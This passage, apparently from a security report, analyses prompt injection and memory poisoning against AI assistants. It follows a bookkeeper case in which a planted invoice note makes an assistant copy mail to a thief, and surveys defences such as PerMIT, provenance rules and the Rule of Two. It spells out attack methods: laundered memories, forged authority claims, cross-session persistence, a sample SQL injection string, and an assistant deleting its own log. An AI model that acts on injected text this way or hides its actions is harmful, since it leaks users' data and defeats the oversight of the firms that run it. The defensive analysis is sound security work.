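| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 | 0.4 | 25.2 | 68.2 | 56.4 |

The plain warning barely helped these four models. The optimised warning seemed to work very well until the attacker adapted, and the attack success rate on Kimi K2.6 then rose tenfold. Tags worked much better on that model but left DeepSeek V4 Pro highly vulnerable, so a firm can't choose a warning without testing it on its own model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost nothing under either of the stronger defences.

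A stronger attack might succeed more often than the low figures suggest. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro with tags, the adapted attack succeeded less often than the original, which suggests that the search for better attacks was far from exhaustive. The plain and optimised warnings didn't stop the models from saving memories when the user asked directly, so they are worth having. But they still depend on the model that reads the invoice to recognise that the warning applies to it.

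### How a summary erases the source

An assistant may correctly note that "an invoice says the bookkeeper wants copies sent to the archive address", but drop "an invoice says" when it condenses its notes. The shortened note looks like something the bookkeeper said herself. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this memory provenance laundering in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. In their example, a web page recommends resuming a certain workflow, and the summary describes that workflow as the user's own.

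The tests covered six small open models, none of them recent. In test cases based on AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the summaries presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The models were told to write helpful memories but weren't required to track sources, so a more careful prompt might give better results.

Filtering the summaries was unreliable because the suspicious wording had often disappeared. With summaries by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a content filter cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 20% on one set of cases, but it also blocked half the legitimate actions. On a second set, with more indirect wording, it stopped no attacks.

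Xu and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on wording. If a claim q in a memory m rests on the observations o₁, …, oₙ, then

auth(q, m) ≤ min(auth(o₁), …, auth(oₙ)).

Here auth is a level of authority, which runs from unknown and external sources, through trusted tools and the user's history, up to text the user has confirmed and system text. A summary can raise a claim's level only if the runtime has recorded the user's approval for that specific use. A summary should also inherit the earliest expiry date and the narrowest scope among its sources. Otherwise, the assistant could renew an old note indefinitely by summarising it.

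A program then compares the memory's authority with the risk of the action. A memory from an external source is enough for looking something up, but sending mail or making a purchase requires the user's confirmation. The archive address came from an invoice, so the note alone could not justify sending a statement there, however often the assistant had rewritten it. To find the relevant memory, the program compares details in the tool call, such as email addresses and account numbers, with those in stored memories. When several memories match, it uses the least trusted.

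This program blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests. That result depends on the labels being correct, and it mostly shows that the program follows its own rule. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade the user to confirm something harmful.

### PerMIT

Under that rule, the model still reads the untrusted memory, which can influence its plan. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, an October preprint, prevent the planning model from reading it at all until someone approves the text. In the bookkeeper's case, the system would work like this:

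1. The runtime labels everything she types as trusted and everything a tool returns as untrusted, including emails and ledger entries.
2. She asks the assistant to email the March statement to the paper supplier. A protected model, which can use tools but can't read untrusted text, plans the work.
3. To find the supplier's address, the protected model sends a request to a second model, the quarantined reader. The reader can search untrusted memories but has no tools.
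4. The protected model receives only a handle, an opaque reference to the result. The handle looks the same even if the reader found nothing.
5. The protected model puts the handle in its call to the mail tool. The runtime looks up the text behind it and displays the exact text, its source and the name of the tool.
6. If the bookkeeper accepts, the runtime creates a trusted copy of the text for use with that tool and sends the mail. If she rejects it, the call fails.

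The protected model never reads the thief's note, so the note can't make it add a copy to the archive. The reader might still return the archive address instead of the supplier's, but the bookkeeper would see that address before the mail went out.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design and have checked the theorems' single-user core with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first theorem, action integrity, guarantees that the user either typed every argument that reaches a sensitive tool, such as the mail tool, or approved it, character for character, for that tool. This holds whatever the attacker writes and however badly either model behaves.

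Reasoning integrity compares two runs of the assistant, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed requests, starting state, random choices and order of events. Their untrusted memories may differ. Let DT be the complete record of what the runtime displayed and which decisions followed, and let Beh be the protected model's behaviour. Then

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂).

Suppose two runs differ in whether the thief's note is in memory. If the bookkeeper sees the same screens and makes the same decisions in both, the protected model must behave identically. The proof covers each kind of reply the protected model can receive. Apart from already trusted text, these are only fixed acknowledgements, handles and decisions, so a hidden memory cannot affect the plan in any other way.

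Both theorems assume that the source labels are correct, that stored entries never change, and that the runtime displays text faithfully. The action integrity theorem also assumes that an acceptance reflects what the user wants. If the user approves a thief's bank account by mistake, the edit still counts as authorised under the theorem.

An approval may also cover more than she expects, because it is tied to a value and a tool but not to a particular task, date or combination of arguments. After she approves an account number for the paper supplier's record, the theorem doesn't rule out the assistant entering the same number in another supplier's record.

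A proof about a design doesn't show that the installed software follows it, either. Jiang and colleagues found an example while testing a rival defence, which should have blocked outgoing mail after the assistant read untrusted content. With two kinds of memory, 2 of 20 attacks on the model GLM-5 got through because the search tool had reported the untrusted content to one component, but the mail tool checked another. PerMIT's runtime could have a similar fault without contradicting either theorem.

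### PerMIT's cost compared with other defences

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email plants a memory that later leads the assistant to send private information to the attacker. The table compares PerMIT with other defences on two models. The other defences all use a memory that the assistant searches by similarity. The usefulness score is an average over seven kinds of harmless task, and all figures are percentages.

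| Defence | Attacks succeeding, Kimi K2.5 | Usefulness, Kimi K2.5 | Attacks succeeding, GPT-5.4 | Usefulness, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 68 | 20 | 99 |
| Quarantine: save nothing after reading untrusted content | 0 | 32 | 0 | 67 |
| Risk check: A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that different memories lead to | 70 | 66 | 25 | 84 |
| Risk check: a model audits each retrieved memory | 0 | 68 | 0 | 92 |
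| PerMIT, accepting every request | 10 | 91 | 0 | 89 |
| PerMIT, with the model checking requests | 0 | 91 | 0 | 83 |
| PerMIT, with a simulated user who is always right | 0 | 91 | 0 | 89 |

Quarantine stopped the attacks here, but it also prevented the assistant from learning anything from its mail, and at least one of the seven kinds of task failed completely. Under quarantine, the bookkeeper's assistant would forget every supplier's message at the end of the session.

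Few attacks succeeded even when PerMIT accepted every request, so most of the protection in this test came from hiding the untrusted text rather than from user confirmation. Confirmation would matter more against an attacker who had studied the system.

The auditing model did about as well as PerMIT on these attacks, with little downside. But nobody had adapted the attacks to the auditor, and earlier experiments with adaptive attackers give little reason to trust such a result. The same objection applies to PerMIT's attack success rates of zero, since Jiang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the checking models for future work. The benchmark has 20 test attacks per configuration. If PerMIT was tested on the same number, its results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Unlike the auditor, PerMIT guarantees that nothing reaches a sensitive tool without passing the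 check.

PerMIT also searches memory differently, so its higher usefulness on Kimi K2.5 doesn't show that confirmation makes an assistant more capable. On GPT-5.4, usefulness fell by ten points even with a perfect user. Each simple task led to about one confirmation request on the models for which Jiang and colleagues report counts. When the four main models checked their own requests, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of the harmless ones, and a small separate checking model wrongly rejected up to 32%.

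The paper doesn't measure how much time people would need to review what the runtime shows them. The bookkeeper's monthly statements come from a tool, so their contents are untrusted and new each month. If she sends 40, the runtime has to display all 40, even if she can review them as a batch. After a few months she may approve them without reading them.

### Leaks between users, with and without an attacker

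If the bookkeeper shares her assistant with a trainee, the ownership field determines which memories each of them can retrieve. Many systems use semantic search, which finds memories by meaning and does not by itself exclude a colleague's notes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports tests in which semantic search returned memories it should have withheld in 43.9% of 164 attempts and missed permitted memories in 14.3% of 28 attempts.

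An attacker can deliberately exploit a shared store. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an early attack that extracts other users' stored records through ordinary prompts. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a study called MemLeak, any one of three measures blocked this kind of disclosure between synthetic users: giving each user a separate store, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership after the search.

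Information can also leak when everyone behaves properly. Bhattarai and Vu imagine a research group whose assistant keeps a shared "playbook" of useful methods. One scientist's preferred settings reveal the direction of her unpublished work, and the assistant summarises them when a colleague asks what the group is doing. Nobody marked the settings as confidential, because she never thought of them as a disclosure.

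Storing each user's memories separately can't prevent an assistant from disclosing a user's information in the wrong context. *Are You Sure?* (2026) describes a scenario in which an assistant books a medical appointment and then a flight, and mentions the user's recent heart surgery in the airline's "special requirements" field. The assistant used the right user's memory, but that memory should not have been available for the flight booking.

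Sharing memories can also make answers wrong. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the assistant that "overdue" means more than 60 days late, because one supplier has generous terms. The trainee later asks how many invoices are overdue, and the assistant applies the bookkeeper's definition to every supplier. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. They wrote harmless conventions of this kind, saved them during one user's session, and had GPT-4o perform related tasks for other users. The convention changed the result in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two hospital databases and 57.4% of runs on Slack tasks.

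These figures show that a memory can be accurate for one person and harmful to another, even when nobody planted it. They don't measure how often contamination occurs in an ordinary office, because the researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, paired them with related tasks, and kept only tasks that GPT-4o had completed correctly without the shared memory.

Yang, Li and colleagues also had a model rewrite each session to remove personal conventions before it was saved. Contamination fell from 57% to 6% on the Slack tasks, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. The hospital assistant saves program code with its notes, and a convention can remain in the code after the rewrite removes it from the text. The resulting errors were often wrong answers with no warning.

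PerMIT also has a scheme for sharing. Once enough users have endorsed an entry for a particular tool (ten in the main tests), other users can skip their own check. If honest reviewers catch a poisoned entry 60% of the time and the attacker controls two identities, each attempt to get one accepted has at most a 0.9% chance of success. Most of that risk comes from a panel that settles disputes, so requiring more endorsements would help little. The scheme needs a large community, and the bookkeeper's firm couldn't supply ten endorsers.

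### Recovering from the false archive note

Suppose the bookkeeper notices the archive address in a sent email on 6 May. By then, the false note has produced several other things:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The assistant saves note A, the supposed preference, from the invoice |
| 2 April | It sends 40 statements with copies to the thief, and saves note B: "sent to the archive address as usual" |
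| 9 April | It turns the job into skill C, a recipe for sending monthly statements |
| 16 April | It writes document D, instructions for the trainee, whose own assistant reads D and saves note E |
| 4 May | It uses skill C to send 40 more statements, again with copies to the thief |

If she deletes only note A, next month's statements will still go to the thief, because skill C contains the address. The skill may also become harder to correct over time. Dash and colleagues warn that some assistants revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as valid, so later steps can come to depend on the hostile step. Note E is in a different assistant's memory, which the bookkeeper can't search. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this route, in which one assistant copies hostile content into a file and an independent assistant reads the file and stores the content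 again.

The firm should first suspend the mail tool and stop both assistants from saving memories, then copy the memory stores and logs before changing anything else. The administrator can trace the May emails back to skill C, then to the April session, and then to note A and the invoice, but only if the runtime logged which memories and skills were in the context window at each tool call.

He then has to search forwards, drawing an arrow from each item to every item the assistant wrote while the first was in its context window. Everything he can reach from note A by following the arrows is suspect, in this case B, C, D and E. This method catches a derived note even if its wording has changed completely, but it also catches harmless notes, such as a supplier's correct telephone number if the assistant saved it during the April session. The firm should therefore set the suspect items aside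 and restore each one only after checking it against its original source.

The arrows may also be incomplete, because a memory system can record only the steps that pass through it. In tests reported in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the system reconstructed all 50 four-step chains of memories and identified every writer correctly. But if the trainee's assistant uses a separate memory system, the firm has to search that system for the archive address and for notes that refer to the arrangement without giving the address.

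Restoring a backup from 2 March would remove A, B and C from the bookkeeper's assistant, but it would also erase two months of genuine memories and leave D and E untouched. The invoice would still be in the mailbox, and if the assistant read it again, it could save the same false preference. The administrator therefore also has to move the invoice somewhere the assistant can't read it.

Some memory systems keep several versions of an entry. In Graphiti and Memora, deleting an extracted fact may leave behind the full session it came from. When the user approves a value, PerMIT creates a trusted copy and keeps the untrusted original. If the bookkeeper had approved the archive address by mistake, deleting only the original would leave a trusted copy that the mail tool accepts without further approval. Deleting only the trusted copy would be safer, since the original would need a new approval,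 but the address could still turn up in a later search.

Deleting memories cannot undo the 80 emails. The firm has to tell the affected suppliers what the thief received, and check every other action the assistant took with a suspect item in its context window, especially changes to bank account details. The firm can correct a wrong account number from paper records, but any money already paid to that account may be lost.

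The bookkeeper should be able to delete her own memories, but the assistant shouldn't be able to delete the log. *Are You Sure?* describes another scenario, in which a hostile email gets an assistant to send out personal information and then delete both the request and its own reply. With a separate log, the administrator could still reconstruct what happened.

The firm also can't count on its staff to notice the next false memory. In conversations analysed in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), people usually didn't correct what an assistant said about them, although some of it may have been true. Before reconnecting the mail tool, the administrator should run the monthly statement job on a copy of the assistant that can't send anything, and check each recipient against the firm's own records.

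## How far the comparison with ordinary software flaws holds

Web developers were dealing with programs that wrongly trusted hostile input, in database queries, saved comments and forged requests, long before anyone could plant a false note in an AI assistant's memory. Most of those flaws now have standard fixes. Some also work for assistants, but they mostly protect the tools around the model, not the text it reads.

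### SQL injection and the missing slot

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose the firm's ledger has a search box, and the program behind it builds each command by pasting whatever someone types between two quotation marks. A search for a supplier called Northfield produces this:

```
SELECT invoice_no, amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Northfield'
```

The database returns Northfield's invoices. If a visitor types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead, the program produces this:

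```
SELECT invoice_no, amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

In this example of SQL injection, the visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Because "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every row, and the visitor sees every supplier's invoices.

The standard repair is a parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The program sends the command with a slot in it, and sends the typed text separately:

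```
Command:  SELECT invoice_no, amount FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
Value:    x' OR 'a'='a
```

The database fixes the structure of the command without using the value. It then searches for a supplier with that value as its name and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type.

The bookkeeper's ledger tool can use the same repair. If the model supplies only a supplier's name and the tool puts it in the slot, a hostile email can't turn the name into a database command. The flaw returns if the tool lets the model write whole SQL commands. Pirch and colleagues tested a related weakness, in which material from an untrusted source adds commands to a tool call. IronClaw withstood the attack, but OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw did not.

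A SQL query can use a question mark as a placeholder to keep data separate from commands, but a prompt has no equivalent. A developer can write "summarise the email below" and put markers around the email, but the model receives the request, the markers and the email as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested one command to steal a file in 212 templates that made varying claims about who was speaking. A plain-text claim that the user was speaking had much the same effect on the model's internal state as the real marker for a user's message. Attacks were more likely to succeed when that internal state more strongly identified the command as the user's.

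Before parameterised queries became common, programmers often relied on escaping, which adds a character telling the database to treat a quotation mark as ordinary text. Escaping can work because a database follows exact rules. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models don't follow such rules reliably. In one example, the body of an email contains punctuation that imitates the start of a second email from a different sender. Even if the mail tool escapes the punctuation correctly, the model may read it as two emails. Across six models, attacks of this kind succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for tool results.

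### Whether anyone can repair prompt injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that developers who think the two flaws are alike will expect a repair that may never exist. A database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query only has to enforce an existing distinction. A language model has no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Detectors, training and markers are attempts to add one, and he thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully repair prompt injection the way parameterised queries repair SQL injection.

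He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a confused deputy that no programmer can correct. He says developers should limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model, and log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker refining an attack. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model. He also endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's information has only that party's privileges. The bookkeeper's assistant would lose access to the ledger while it read the supplier's email. That would stop the fraudulent edit, but the assistant also couldn't compare the invoice with the ledger unless the firm split the job between components.

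Bhattarai and Vu argue from the history of ordinary software flaws that a repair is available for AI assistants. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting all arose because systems treated data as potentially executable. In each case, they argue, the solution was to change the architecture rather than to make the database or processor better at recognising attacks. Pirch and colleagues similarly expect established operating-system techniques to fix many of the weaknesses they found, although they consider some abilities of assistants insecure by design.

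Much of this apparent conflict arises because the sources discuss different layers. David C describes the prompt, and Bhattarai and Vu agree that training can't guarantee that a model will separate instructions from data there. Their fix applies to the tool call, where David C also wants safeguards outside the model. An email can therefore cause the model to request a forbidden payment, but a separate program can still block it.

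Bhattarai and Vu disagree with David C about how much risk remains. They claim that their architecture makes unauthorised actions impossible, while he tells firms to plan for a risk that no product can remove. The bookkeeper's case supports him, because her assistant sometimes has to make the same edit that a thief would want. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their guarantee doesn't cover harm through permitted actions. It is still valuable, but it is narrower than a parameterised query's guarantee, because hostile text can influence which permitted action the assistant proposes.

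David C's larger worry is that businesses are now adding language models to their software as they once added databases to websites, often without protecting them. He says SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults.

### Stored cross-site scripting and memory poisoning

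In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker uses a website's saved content against its visitors. For example, the attacker might post a product review that contains a short JavaScript program. The site saves the review and shows it to other people, whose browsers run the program as if it were the site's own code. The program can then act in each visitor's account.

The main fix is to encode the review before displaying it. The site replaces characters that could begin a piece of code with harmless equivalents, which the browser shows but never runs. Many sites also send a content security policy, which specifies the scripts the browser may run.

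Memory poisoning works the same way. The attacker plants the text once, and it takes effect in a later session with the victim's rights. But nobody knows how to encode a sentence so that a model can interpret it without any risk of being influenced by it. PerMIT comes closest by giving the planning model an opaque handle instead of the remembered text, but the plan then can't draw on the content. The content security policy has a better equivalent in the program that blocks mail to unapproved addresses. Both limit what can happen, whatever the stored text contains.

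A browsing assistant can also reintroduce something like cross-site scripting on sites that have fixed it. Choi and colleagues put fake page elements into the kind of content that ordinary users can post, such as reviews. Three browsing assistants, Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser, then clicked on elements the attacker had chosen. Encoding the review protects the visitor's browser, but the assistant reads the review as text and can still mistake part of it for a button.

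### Cross-site request forgery and signed-in assistants

When someone signs in to a bank's website, her browser stores a cookie that identifies her and attaches it to later requests to the bank. In cross-site request forgery, she visits a hostile page in another tab, and the page makes her browser send the bank a transfer request. The browser attaches the cookie, so the bank's server processes the request as if she had made it.

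Banks can prevent this by putting a long random value in their transfer form and rejecting any request without it. Browsers don't let one site read another site's pages, so the hostile page can't get the value. A site can also set its cookie so that browsers don't attach it to requests that start on other sites.

Suppose the firm gives the bookkeeper's assistant a sixth tool that operates her browser. The assistant reads a hostile page, follows its instructions, opens the bank's real transfer form and submits it. The request contains the correct random value and comes from the bank's own page, so it passes both defences. The browser still keeps the two sites apart, but the assistant carries the attacker's request from one to the other.

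The bank therefore needs a confirmation that the assistant can't provide, such as an approval on the bookkeeper's phone that shows the amount and the recipient. A code sent by email wouldn't work, because the assistant can read her mail.

The ordinary software fix is more useful against the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, which open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The assistant's website could show the full text of any request that arrives through a link and wait for the user to press "send" before acting on it, though the user would still have to read the text.

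### Non-executable memory

A program might reserve 64 bytes of memory for a customer's name. If it doesn't check the name's length, an attacker can send a longer one that overwrites adjacent memory, including the address of the instruction the program should run next. The attacker replaces that address with the location of his own bytes, and the processor runs them as code.

Modern operating systems reduce this danger by marking regions of memory as either writable or executable. An attacker can still write bytes into a data region, but the processor will not run them. It checks only how the region is marked, not whether the bytes look like code.

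Pirch and colleagues describe prompt injection research as an attempt to build the same protection for language models, but they don't consider the results a robust boundary. Programs outside the model can label untrusted text and check the tool calls that result from it, but the model itself has no separate region for text that it can read but can't follow as instructions.

Even a perfect defence against injected instructions would leave assistants vulnerable to false data. Ordinary software has a close precedent. Once processors blocked injected code, attackers learned to inject only data, using addresses that made a program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order. Choi and colleagues found that, against the best defences for assistants they tested, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but false data that imitated trusted data succeeded up to 50% of the time.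 In one attack, a comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers, and programming assistants ran the commands it recommended.

| Classic flaw | Standard repair | Counterpart in an assistant | Does the repair carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Parameterised queries | Prompt injection | Yes for values in a tool call, no for text the model reads |
| Stored cross-site scripting | Encoding saved text, with a list of permitted scripts | Memory poisoning | No for encoding, yes for limits on what may happen |
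| Cross-site request forgery | A random value in the site's own form | A web page that triggers signed-in actions | No, because the assistant submits the real form |
| Code injection | Non-executable memory | Data that the model reads as instructions | Only through checks outside the model |

### An attack that is only a claim

A wrong account number in an invoice can do harm without any instruction, as *SPA* (2026) also points out, and so can a false claim about authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The assistant should probably help if she has approved it, but the same statement is an attack if she hasn't.

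One study tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector for prompt injection, on 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. The detectors had to distinguish the email that contained a claim of authority, for example that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, from the one that contained only a neutral request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.43 and 0.59. These low scores aren't surprising, because the detectors were given only the email, which can't show whether the claim in it is true.

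The researchers also asked two models to handle the emails for a user who had requested only a summary, so neither model should have replied. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the emails that claimed authority and 50% of the neutral ones. The false claims made little difference, and the model's main failure was ignoring the limits of the user's request. A separate automated search for persuasive contexts was much more effective, succeeding against an email assistant 96.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a fixed set of attacks.

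Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can solve this problem. If the assistant rejects every claim of approval, it will ignore genuine approvals, and if it accepts plausible claims, an attacker can write a plausible one. The argument depends on the assistant having no way to check. The bookkeeper's firm could keep approvals in a register that outsiders can't edit, and a program could then ignore any approval that appears only in an email. But no register can cover every fact that might matter, such as whether an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave, which is the claim in another of their example emails.

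An AI assistant may have to assess whether a supplier's story is true, a task the bookkeeper's search box never performed. The closest precedent is invoice fraud against people, which firms fight by calling the supplier back and requiring a second signature.

### Why one passing test proves little

Programmers usually confirm a repair by writing a test that reproduces the flaw, so that it fails on the old version and passes on the new one. For the ledger's search box, a single test with the hostile supplier name is good evidence that the repair works, because the programmer also knows why the parameterised query will handle every other name safely.

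An attack on a model may fail on one run and succeed on the next. Pirch and colleagues therefore tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once. If an attack works one time in five, all three attempts will fail about 51% of the time (0.8³), so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Some ordinary software flaws are also intermittent, such as those that depend on which of two operations finishes first, but a programmer can remove the cause by forcing the operations into a fixed order. Making a model's output repeatable wouldn't remove the weakness, because an attacker could still find a wording that worked and would then know that it worked every time.

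More runs give a better estimate. A patched assistant would have to resist an attack about 3,000 times in a row before the firm could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below one in a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to that wording, that model and those surrounding documents. David C makes a similar point about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways.

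A patch can also pass its own test while making something else worse. SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign and the original model on 4,300 emails containing injections written by people, and neither model sent any of the forbidden messages. But the original model warned the user about 89.8% of the injections, while SecAlign warned about only 54.6%. On the paired emails that claimed authority, SecAlign sent unwanted replies 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the original.

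Ordinary tests still work for programs outside the model. Bhattarai and Vu suggest turning every successful attack into a permanent test. For the bookkeeper's firm, such a test could send the mail-checking program a message addressed to a stranger and check that the program blocks it. The result doesn't depend on how the attacker got the model to write the message, so the test remains useful when the firm changes models.

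### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a security non-profit, publishes separate lists of the ten main risks for web applications and for AI agents. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) bases eight of its entries on data from more than 2.8 million applications and the other two on a survey of practitioners. The agent list is based on expert judgement, so its order doesn't show how common each risk is. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, and Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, connect most of the entries to known incidents.

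The matches below are approximate, since OWASP accepts that its web categories overlap.

| Risk for agents | Closest risk for web applications | What is different for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Injection | The model can't reliably separate commands from data |
| Tool misuse | Broken access control | The assistant may misuse a tool that it is allowed to use |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Broken access control, authentication failures | Little |
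| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | Software supply-chain failures | A harmful component may be plain text |
| Unexpected code execution | Injection | The model may write the harmful code itself |
| Memory and context poisoning | Data integrity failures, injection | The assistant may rewrite and spread the false entry |
| Insecure communication between agents | Authentication failures | Little |
| Cascading failures | Mishandling of exceptional conditions, in part | One agent's false belief may look like a normal result to the next |
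| Exploitation of human trust | None | A confident explanation may persuade a person to approve harm |
| Rogue agents | None | The assistant may cause harm without an attacker |

Privilege abuse, supply-chain attacks, code execution and insecure communication are mostly familiar software flaws that now also occur in AI assistants. Firms already know how to limit accounts, review components, isolate programs and authenticate messages, though a skill written in plain English is harder to review than code. Goal hijack and memory poisoning have causes that software security already has names for, but they don't have the established fixes. Tool misuse is a mixture, since TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes it to excessive privileges, poisoned inputs and ambiguous prompts, and a firm can fix only the first with ordinary access controls. Exploitation of trust and rogue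 agents resemble fraud and employee misconduct more than they resemble web security flaws.

Some flaws on the web list, such as misconfiguration, cryptographic failures and poor logging, are not separate entries on the agent list, but assistants still have them. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw. They also found that OpenClaw's security audit checked for a dangerous programming function but missed it if the opening parenthesis was on the next line. By May 2026, about six months after its release, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including 5 rated critical.

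## How weaknesses in instructions, memory and permissions combine

OWASP lists goal hijack, memory poisoning and privilege abuse separately, but a single attack can depend on all three. Chen and colleagues sort failures into nine classes, from prompt injection to weak governance, and note that one incident may belong to several. An attack that combines weaknesses is hard to notice because each part may look harmless, but the firm can stop it by removing any one of the weaknesses it depends on.

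### One attack over two sessions

Yang and colleagues introduce their benchmark with the example of an email that misrepresents a user's wishes about forwarding outgoing invoices. A thief could use the same trick on the bookkeeper's assistant within a week.

On Monday she asks her assistant what the paper supplier wants. The thief again controls the supplier's mailbox, and this time his email includes a false preference for sending copies of her outgoing invoices to an "accounts archive". The assistant summarises the email and saves the preference. On Thursday, in a new session, she types, "Send this week's invoices to the clients." The runtime loads the saved preference, and the assistant sends each invoice to the right client with a copy to the thief. He now knows who owes the firm money, how much and by when, which is enough to write the clients a convincing payment demand.

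| Step | Boundary crossed | Single control that would have stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the runtime adds the email to the context window | Instructions: a stranger's text joins the bookkeeper's request | A separate reader without tools that returns only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount |
| Monday: the model accepts the request and calls the memory tool | Instructions: data acts as a command | No reliable one, since training only lowers the chance |
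| Monday: the runtime saves the note | Memory: the thief's claim becomes the bookkeeper's preference | A program that holds the note back until she confirms it |
| Thursday: the runtime loads the note | Memory: Monday's text influences an unrelated task | A recorded source and scope that limit the note to the paper supplier's own account |
| Thursday: the mail tool sends the copies | Permissions: the assistant uses the bookkeeper's rights for the thief | A token for this task that covers only the clients' recorded addresses |

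These controls stop different attacks. Suppose the thief's note had instead given a new bank account for the firm, to include in the message with each invoice. A limit on recipients wouldn't help, because the mail would go only to the right clients, but the bookkeeper could have rejected the note when asked to confirm it on Monday. That confirmation wouldn't help if the thief's address reached Thursday's session some other way, such as through a comment in a client's record, but the limit on recipients would still block the copies. For this attack, the limit is the best single control, because it needs only an exact comparison of addresses and doesn't rely on the bookkeeper's attention.

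Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this cross-session stored prompt injection in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* and divide it into the stages of injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. They tested five models by ending each session after the attack, deleting the conversation but keeping the stored files and memories, and then starting a new session with a harmless request. About 42% of the attacks got through all four stages.

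Monitoring one session at a time would probably miss the attack on the bookkeeper. Monday's log shows that the assistant read an email and saved a note, and Thursday's shows that it sent invoices when she asked. The only thing that looks odd is an unfamiliar address. The bookkeeper may not notice any harm, because her clients are the ones who might pay the thief. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that also puts the hostile text and its effects in separate sessions, classifies attacks by their victims.

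### The lethal trifecta

Rather than trying to detect each attack, a firm can avoid giving an assistant a dangerous combination of abilities. In June 2025 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described one such combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). It has three conditions:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning that text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model by any route.
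- It can communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal data.

Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant that meets all three conditions into handing over private data. The bookkeeper's assistant meets them because it has access to the ledger, her inbox and outgoing mail. A single tool can also meet all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish that code by proposing a change to a project.

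The third condition is easy to overlook. Even if the firm removed the mail-sending tool, the assistant might send data out by loading an image from a web address that contains the data, or by giving the bookkeeper a link to click.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A thief who gets the assistant to change a supplier's bank details can receive the firm's money without any private data leaving the firm. Willison acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

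### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and on a similar rule for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an assistant to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
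- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties without a new session (which Meta describes as one with a fresh context window), the assistant shouldn't work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision by human approval or another reliable means of validation. Property C includes changes such as editing a supplier's record, so the rule covers the bank-account fraud that the trifecta misses.

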